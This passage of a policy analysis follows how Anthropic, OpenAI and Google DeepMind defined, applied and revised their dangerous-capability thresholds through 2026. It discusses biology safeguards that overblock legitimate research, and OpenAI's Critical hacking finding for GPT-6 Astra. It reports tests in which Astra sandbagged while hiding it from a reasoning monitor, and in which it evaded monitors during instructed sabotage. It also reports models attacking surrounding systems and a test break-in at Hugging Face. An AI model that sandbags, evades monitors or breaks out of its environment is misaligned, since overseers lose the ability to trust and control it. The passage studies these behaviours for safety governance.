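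The High label, which both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra carried, is also a poor guide to how well a product is protected. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. It answered 99% of the harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no clear jump in biological ability over earlier models. But with the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests on one sensitive test. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, and the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

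### The case for a minimum

A threshold that every model has passed can still set a minimum level of safeguards. Every building needs fire exits, and the requirement is useful even though it doesn't help tenants choose between buildings. Wide coverage is an advantage because attackers can choose among models. Protecting nine out of ten achieves little if the tenth is just as capable and has no protection. NTI had encouraged other developers to copy OpenAI's precautionary approach, so the spread of the label is partly the result it wanted.

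Anthropic now puts less work into deciding whether a model deserves the CB-1 designation, but the designation still has a consequence because it comes with a set of protections. For Claude Sonnet 5, these have the same main parts as the original ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic considers them at least as strong.

The argument is weaker for OpenAI, which adapts its safeguards to each model. In the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an answer midway, but it lists them for Sol and Terra and not for Luna. A cheaper model may need less protection, but outsiders cannot tell from the word "High" which safeguards every such model must have. The gap between 66% and 90% in SecureBio's test is another reason to define the minimum by results. A regulator could require any designated model to block a certain share of dangerous requests in an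 outside group's test, without blocking too many harmless ones.

### What Claude Fable 5's users paid

The main drawback of a designation is its effect on those harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it went beyond its older, narrower filters because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. It admitted that the safeguards were too broad, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined them.

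Anthropic's early data showed that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any such fallback, including those for hacking and other topics. But the safeguards affected users unevenly, and a biologist met them constantly while a programmer might never notice them. For customers who built their own software on the model, Anthropic by default blocked requests that triggered the safeguards unless the customer had set up a fallback. The blocking became "a running joke", Constantin reported, and some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task.

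In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier follows and retrained it. In testing, this reduced the number of biology-related requests diverted from Fable 5 by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the new classifier still catches everything it should, Anthropic now considers about 85% of the previously diverted requests acceptable to answer. Users can now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Fable 5 still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says it is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The later Claude Fable 5.2 also diverts many biology questions, and research teams can apply for adjusted safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

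A developer that expects over-blocking to bring complaints and drive away customers has a reason to decide that its next model falls just short of a threshold. Anthropic responded to complaints about Claude Fable 5 by narrowing the safeguards and keeping the designation. That is better than changing the designation, because a classifier can wrongly flag coursework even if the designation is correct. But it allows a developer to keep a designation while gradually weakening the safeguards that come with it. Anthropic published how many fewer requests it diverts, but not how many dangerous ones the new classifier misses. Outsiders need both figures to judge whether the change was an improvement.

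Unpopular safeguards can also push a developer towards firmer language. In its June system card, Anthropic found it difficult to be fully confident that the model passed CB-1. In August, while explaining the blocks to frustrated users, it wrote that its assessments "show that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. The statements are compatible, because Anthropic did not specify in August that the actor was a novice. But a reader of the August post could easily think Anthropic had settled whether the model passed CB-1.

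### Models that anyone can download

These compromises are possible only if the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without the developer's classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion two days before GPT-5.

OpenAI's staff therefore acted as the attacker, fine-tuning the larger model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on dangerous biology tasks with web browsing. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach High. It did worse than o3, and on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to it. This test was more demanding than just removing the model's refusals, and it suits open weights because it measures what a capable attacker could turn the model into.

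The comparisons with o3 and with other open-weight models are less reassuring. o3 might itself have counted as High under OpenAI's later approach. Other open-weight models are a moving baseline, so the comparison with them may justify the release, but it doesn't show that the model is below OpenAI's fixed line.

OpenAI's classification of gpt-oss-120b was consistent with how it treated a similar model at the time. It had described gpt-oss-120b as nearly equal to o4-mini on core reasoning tests, and its High designation for GPT-5 did not name gpt-5-thinking-mini, the successor to o4-mini. By July 2026, even OpenAI's cheapest new model was High. If OpenAI wanted to release the weights of a model with Luna's abilities, it would presumably have to label that model High too. Its framework requires sufficient safeguards before release, but users who had the weights could remove most of them.

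A precautionary designation therefore has far more serious consequences for an open-weight model. It could prevent release altogether, whereas designating a hosted model just annoys some users. A developer in doubt has a reason to designate a hosted model and clear an open-weight one, even if the two are equally capable. One way to avoid this problem is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks in 2026. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge, which is harder than switching off a filter.

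Open weights also limit what a minimum standard for hosted models can achieve, because attackers can switch to an equally capable model that is free to download.

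## Have the thresholds stayed the same since they were first reached?

The thresholds have changed a good deal. Google DeepMind reworded its threshold for weapons within two months of its first alert, and OpenAI promised in August 2026 to rewrite its framework. Anthropic made the largest changes, replacing its whole policy in February 2026 and amending the new one four times by July. The safeguards it first applied to Claude Opus 4 have lasted better than the threshold that triggered them.

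### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second contains measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

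| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Apply protections of at least that strength to more kinds of request | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |
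| Automated research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test the models' alignment and publish the findings | Make the same argument for attackers backed by leading states and for insiders up to the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

The gap between the two lists widens as the danger grows. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously for CB-1, but for automated research it offers no guarantee about how safe its models will be. A finding like the one about Claude Opus 4 therefore has much the same consequence as it did in 2025, while a finding at a higher level now has a much weaker one. The Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite wrote in a personal post that, under the old version, crossing the next biology threshold would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally.

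Anthropic explained the split by saying that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a report on its models' risks, published every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals. It grades itself on these goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

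The rewrite also replaced CBRN-3, the threshold that had led to the ASL-3 protections, with CB-1. The new threshold no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and its definition leaves out the comparison with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic did not mention either change when it announced the new policy.

### Why the thresholds did not build a consensus

Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt joint action. When a model reached one, the company would apply the safeguards itself, then use its evidence to urge other developers and governments to act too. In February 2026, it reported that this had mostly failed, although there had been "some of this effect".

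Anthropic put much of the blame on a "zone of ambiguity", in which its quick biology tests provided no strong argument that its models were either safe or dangerous. It had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the trials end.

Anthropic's verdict is the most direct evidence on whether determinations persuade others. Anthropic made the first of these determinations and had the unpublished results, so no one was better placed to use the case of Claude Opus 4 to persuade governments to act. The verdict also suggests that the argument failed because a precautionary determination establishes only doubt, which is enough reason for a company to protect its own model but not for a government to impose costs on everyone.

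There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. Anthropic was using the failure to justify giving up its old commitment, so it had some interest in emphasising it. Anthropic also named other causes, including a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety. A definite finding that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous might have failed in that climate too.

Other developers were easier to influence than governments. According to Anthropic, some of them built biological-weapons classifiers similar to its own. But a company can copy a classifier without agreeing that any model has crossed a threshold.

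The employee who led the rewrite argues in the post that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that models would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a chance. If that is right, better wording would not have saved the plan, because early evidence is too weak to persuade governments, and by the time the evidence is strong enough, the danger has already arrived. This is a serious problem for any red line that depends on proof that a particular model is dangerous, but less so for one that takes effect when a developer cannot show that its model is safe.

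### Did the new definition of CB-2 move the line?

Anthropic reworded CB-2 on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The new definition is also in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Harder to cross |
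| People helped | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Probably easier to cross, since a stronger team needs less from the model |
| Work covered | Making or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | Everything from design to deployment | Harder to cross |
| Damage | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
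| Baseline | None given | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Clearer |

The new definition is clearer, but it also makes the threshold easier to reach in some ways and harder in others. The biggest change is probably to the amount of help required. Saving a weapons team months of work might well count as significant help, but a model would not cross the new threshold unless it could replace the kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps only hundreds in the world.

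Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 between two of its decisions. In April it decided that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, and in June it decided under the new definition that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it either. The new definition may have changed the June result, because Anthropic also thought then that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the wording it had just dropped. Whether the model would have crossed the old threshold depends mainly on whether that help extended to weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

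The new definition may still be better. It names the obstacle that the model would remove, which gives other developers something to test, while the old wording, "significantly help", leaves each developer to decide what counts. But anyone who cites the 2026 verdicts on CB-2 as a series should know that the definition changed partway through.

### Did the automated research threshold move?

Before rewriting its policy, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy omitted that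 threshold.

This change removed the lower threshold rather than clarifying it, though the practical effect was smaller than it might seem. The threshold's main requirement was that Anthropic explain how it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already begun to publish such explanations for its most capable models, without waiting for a finding that they had reached the threshold. It also added a threshold for AI systems that have enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage.

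It then reworded the remaining threshold twice, in April and July.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses it | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Compared with | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | Both the pace expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace seen without it |
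| Cause | Not specified | Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and even faster progress must seem likely to follow |
| Timing | When a model has the ability | When Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling |

The April change was mostly a clarification. Some readers had thought the threshold might mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the pace of progress. These are very different, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Doubling the pace is also a large step. In Anthropic's example, developers normally get 3 times as much computing power in a year and use it 3 times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, they would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

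In July Anthropic settled a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the usual pace of progress but AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue at the same speed. It wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The decision fits that purpose, but it excludes a situation that a reader of the earlier text could have counted as a crossing.

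By July the text also allowed a crossing to come earlier, because Anthropic could now declare one on the basis of what it expected.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic used that freedom on 10 November 2026. In an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, it reported that it had met the automated research threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compared the filing with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

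The two statements are consistent, but together they show how far the threshold had moved from the February text, which defined it by what "a model" could do. The November finding does not name a model. It appeared in a share prospectus, an odd place to publish a decision meant to inform other developers, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

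The new definition was precise enough for outsiders to dispute whether it had been met. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which had access to a private version, calculated 1.97 from the figures there, according to Zinner. The gap of 0.03 between that result and 2 is surely smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

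Outsiders cannot settle the argument because they lack the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Outsiders have reason to want that evidence, since METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

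### What happens if a competitor is careless

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent protection.

Anthropic has since reversed the default for models that cross the automated research threshold. It now promises to delay such models in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead.
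- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

A single careless competitor with a comparable model frees Anthropic from both promises. The change matters even more when nobody knows how careful a competitor is, which Anthropic expects to happen often. In that case, the old policy still bound Anthropic to its own safeguards because it could not show that the competitor was careless, but the new policy does not.

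When METR proposed the exception in 2023, it said that a developer that continued because of its competitors should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic kept a milder form of this duty. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must publish the comparison. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that the board consults, must approve.

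A treaty could not use either version of the exception as it stands. Red lines exist mainly to restrain the least careful developer, and both versions let that developer loosen the limits on everyone else.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's position was less settled. In November, three months after promising to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, it was still using the "High" label, which it gave to GPT-6.2 Astra in biology. The rewrite could change what "High" means, so citations of the label should specify the version of the framework.

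Google DeepMind reported that it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached CBRN uplift 1. Seven weeks later, the company redefined that level, so the earlier statement does not show whether the model meets the current definition.

### Learning or a broken promise?

Anthropic presents its revisions as the result of learning, and GovAI partly shares that view. In a post, the employee who led the rewrite said they had always thought of the first policy as a draft to improve, and asked readers to judge each change on its merits. The post's best argument is that Anthropic was under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models had not reached the higher thresholds, because crossing them would have forced it to slow down alone. The employee did not think this pressure had led to any unreasonable decisions, but expected honesty to be easier once a finding had less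 drastic consequences.

Later events give this argument some support. Nine months after removing the automatic consequence, Anthropic declared a major threshold met, although it did not yet think any released model had met it. Its more modest goals have also produced results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged that the system met its goal of matching or beating all the participants in the company's bug bounties.

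Critics including Zvi Mowshowitz regard the rewrite as a broken promise. The old policy allowed for amendments, but its opening lines described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The employee conceded that people could easily think the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it reached the levels where keeping it would have been hardest, which are also the levels where a promise of restraint is most valuable.

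The amendments since February have strengthened some review and transparency commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it promised to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. That month it also stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and it now guarantees only that at least 200 employees will receive them.

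Anthropic has also held back when no rule clearly required it to. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he described the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral". He proposed legislation based on similar principles.

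Both readings are plausible, because a revision can improve a company's decisions and still break a promise. The critics' point matters more for red lines, because a limit has to hold even when the party it restrains has good reasons to regret it, and Anthropic's old commitment did not hold.

### What can be cited when the text changes

A lawmaker or treaty negotiator who wants to use a determination could cite the wording of the threshold, the evidence or the safeguards.

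The wording is the least reliable of these to cite without specifying a version. A law that referred to "Anthropic's CB-2 threshold" would have changed meaning in May 2026 without any legislator voting on it. A law can avoid this by copying the definition into its text or citing a numbered version. Anthropic makes this easy by keeping old versions of its policy online, most of them with the changes marked. It still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

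The evidence holds up better, because redefining a threshold does not change earlier results. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 still scored 2.53 times as high as those written with only the internet, whatever Anthropic now calls the threshold. Outsiders can apply a different definition to the same result if the developer has published enough detail. They can do this for much of the biology evidence, but hardly at all for the finding on automated research.

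The safeguards have been the most stable. In every version of the policy since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that reach CB-1, including classifiers at least as robust as its first classifiers, though it reserves the right to change the details. A regulator could turn this promise into a minimum standard by measuring how well the May 2025 protections worked and requiring later models to do at least as well in an independent test. That standard would stay in force even if Anthropic rewrote its policy again.

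## What happened when a model first reached OpenAI's Critical threshold?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Critical is the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, and no OpenAI model had reached it before. In the four weeks before the release, OpenAI held back some of Astra's training and strengthened its safeguards.

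### From doubt to a finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of testing. The company told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

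| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | May meet Critical | Explained a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 1 September | Meets Critical | Announced a release "soon", with limits on the strongest hacking functions |
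| 3 September | Reaches Critical | Released GPT-6 Astra |

Press coverage sometimes confused OpenAI's doubt about whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold with a finding that it had. On 18 August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI did not announce that conclusion until two weeks later.

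Under the framework's second version, which applied to Astra, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find flaws that a software's makers do not know about and write working attacks on them, at every level of severity and in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

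OpenAI's summary of its finding, in *Path to Astra* (2026), follows the first condition. The strongest evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory, and supervised it for safety without suggesting ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to break through those of the official release. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

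Astra also scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but this is weaker evidence because those flaws may have been in its training data. In one case it failed to use the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found a large improvement but was less conclusive about the threshold. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reported that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI described successes against only two hardened products, which is weak evidence for the "many" in the threshold's definition. The finding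 therefore required judgement, and OpenAI chose the more serious label because there was doubt.

### Why OpenAI could be more definite about hacking than about biology

Developers made the biological determinations of 2025 because they were uncertain about their models' capabilities, and more than a year later OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology partly as a precaution. For hacking, OpenAI went from uncertainty to a finding in 25 days.

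The main reason is probably that developers can test hacking directly. A developer can let a model attack a copy of a real browser, see whether the attack works and then tell the browser's makers about the flaw. Biology has no equivalent test. A regulator could reasonably demand proof of capability before restricting a model for its hacking skills, but in biology that proof might never come in time.

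A demonstrated attack is also hard to fake, but a model could pretend to be weak. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so on purpose. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reason for less confidence in verdicts that a model falls below a threshold, such as OpenAI's verdict that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement, but it does not weaken the Critical finding.

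### What Critical required in 2023 and in 2025

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version changed the definition of Critical and the consequences of reaching it.

| | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First condition for Critical in cybersecurity | Working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
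| Further development | Allowed only for models with a "post-mitigation score of 'high' or below" | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Release | Allowed only for models with a "post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

As late as February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated both 2023 limits in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

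The 2023 limits applied to a model's "post-mitigation" score, which OpenAI assigned with the model's safeguards in place. OpenAI could therefore continue developing a model that was Critical without safeguards if the safeguards lowered its score to High, and could release it if they lowered the score to Medium. If the model was still Critical with safeguards, OpenAI had to stop developing it, except for work to make it safer.

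In version 2, the label describes what the model can do, and safeguards do not change the label. OpenAI separately judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, so Astra could be rated Critical and still be available to the public.

OpenAI might have been able to release Astra under the old rules too. The ordinary version completed only 2.4% of requests to write demonstration attacks, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. OpenAI could have argued that the ordinary version was no worse than Medium, which in 2023 meant, for example, more than doubling attackers' speed at key tasks. Under the old framework, limiting access to trusted users could also count as a safeguard. But OpenAI would have had to show that the product with its safeguards was below a stated level. Version 2 has no such level, so the company only had to judge that the remaining risk was small enough.

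The old definition of Critical was also harder to meet. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that Astra could attack "all software projects", as the first condition required. Its attacks on the browser and the operating system look more like the 2023 description of High, which covered high-value attacks on hardened targets without human help. Unless Astra met the second condition, which has not changed, it would probably have been rated High in 2023. OpenAI had therefore made the Critical label easier to reach and the requirements that come with it easier to meet.

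The 2023 framework was also meant to prompt action earlier. In one of its worked examples, OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. It stops training the model until safeguards are ready and, if it can find qualified auditors, has them check the result. In 2026, Astra already had the abilities by the time OpenAI learned that it might be Critical. OpenAI allowed training that met its new rules to continue, and it mentioned no outside audit when it announced that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August.

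In a 2025 post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the old Critical level as "do not train further" and objected that the new version treated ordinary layers of safeguards as probably sufficient even for Critical dangers. OpenAI released Astra on roughly that basis.

Even version 2's requirement to halt never took full effect. OpenAI had not written the Critical standard for safeguards and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but by the time Astra did, it had only promised a rewrite. In the 1 September post announcing the finding, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards had to stop malicious users and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. If that description counts as the missing standard, OpenAI met the condition for continuing on the same day it formally found that Astra had reached the threshold. The weeks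 of doubt before the finding had given OpenAI time to prepare.

### What the finding changed

The threshold's effects are hard to separate from those of a break-in in July, when other OpenAI models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI began the two-week training pause after that incident, before it publicly expressed any doubts about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down.

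Other measures followed more directly from the determination. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, not just training and testing. It required the strictest isolation from the internet and other internal systems, encrypted stored copies of the model, and kept many research projects on hold until they complied. Product work and most research continued, so this was not a general freeze, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out.

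The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A fast AI agent can do a great deal in an hour, so isolation had to provide much of the protection.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, ordinary users could get help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but not with writing attacks. A small group of testers received the more advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to vetted defenders. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added filters for what the model let through. Four outside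 companies tried to get past all the safeguards and found no method that OpenAI considered serious.

The evidence about Astra's own behaviour was mixed. In a test based on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that a lack of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra could control its written reasoning better, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors when OpenAI told it to carry out sabotage. Monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning did much better, and caught every attack in one such test. OpenAI thus released Astra with a known weakness in one layer of its safeguards, which other layers partly offset.

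No outside body had to approve the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic withheld a model without a threshold

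In April 2026 Anthropic had gone further with Claude Mythos Preview, withholding it from the general public and giving it to selected companies so they could find and fix flaws in important software. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely.

Anthropic based this decision on a separate judgement about hacking. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not treat cyberattacks as a major category, and the company had concluded that catastrophic risks under the policy remained low. The precautionary CB-1 designation for biology does not explain the decision either, since Anthropic has publicly released other models with that designation.

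Mowshowitz found it alarming that the policy had missed the most important danger, but somewhat reassuring that Anthropic held the model back anyway. He concluded that outsiders have to trust the company to act sensibly when its rules do not require it. Anthropic also conducted a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely, because a misaligned model could have damaged the company's own systems. OpenAI later introduced a similar check for Astra.

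The company without a relevant threshold therefore imposed the stronger restriction. This is only one comparison, and the circumstances differed. Defenders had several more months to prepare before Astra's release, OpenAI had safeguards designed for the purpose, and Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, about two months after the original. Still, a developer's willingness to hold back may matter more than whether it has written a threshold. If the developer is less willing next time, though, outsiders can point to a written threshold.

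### A brake or a ban?

The threshold probably slowed OpenAI. The company had written the obligation before Astra existed, cited it when pausing work, and made real sacrifices. Axios suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities. But OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand, so nobody outside the company can measure the delay. The July break-in accounts for part of the delay, and only 27 days passed between the first public warning and the release.

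OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can manage to slow part of its work for a few weeks, but it is weak evidence about longer pauses, such as stopping for a year. Forlini reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for tools to coordinate such slowdowns across companies and countries.

OpenAI's Critical threshold turned out to set conditions for release rather than prohibit the model. A reasonable argument for this in cybersecurity is that the skills that help attackers also help defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote reports and fixes for the flaws it found, and a ban on building it would have prevented that benefit. But this argument better supports giving the model to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, than releasing it to everyone.

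Version 2 also has no level above Critical. A model far more dangerous than Astra would get the same label, and OpenAI would again have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. A treaty that banned every model meeting OpenAI's definition would have outlawed Astra, while one that copied OpenAI's rules for such models would have let the company release it on its own judgement. Negotiators who want something in between could borrow the idea behind the 2023 limits and cap how dangerous a product may be with its safeguards in place. An outside tester could check this before release.

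## When have governments adopted limits first set by scientists or industry?

Governments have adopted limits first set by scientists or industry at least twice in biology. In 1976, 16 months after scientists proposed safety rules for genetic engineering, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, made those rules conditions of its grants. The second case, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, has taken far longer. Leading manufacturers agreed on a common procedure in 2009, but the US government's enforceable version does not take full effect until October 2027.

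### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, some of the scientists making recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) worried that the resulting microbes could spread disease. The regulatory overview *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that most of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists at handling dangerous organisms. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks.

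The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA met in California in February 1975. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) bases its conclusions on two principles, that researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants sorted experiments into classes and assigned each a level of containment. They also wrote that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

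Scientists rather than firms first set the limits on recombinant DNA research, and federal funding made them enforceable. According to the history *Asilomar Goes Underground*, NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and based them largely on the Asilomar discussions. The guidelines kept the principle of matching containment to risk, but researchers who ignored it now risked losing a grant as well as the approval of their colleagues. *Pathogen Security* explains that the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received federal funds for such research, including experiments paid for with other money. Other federal agencies then adopted the guidelines.

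Some cities went further. Ann Arbor, Michigan, was the first to regulate the research, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, held the most visible debate. Cambridge's council treated the research as a public health issue in a crowded city, which gave it a reason to care about any laboratory there, whoever funded the work.

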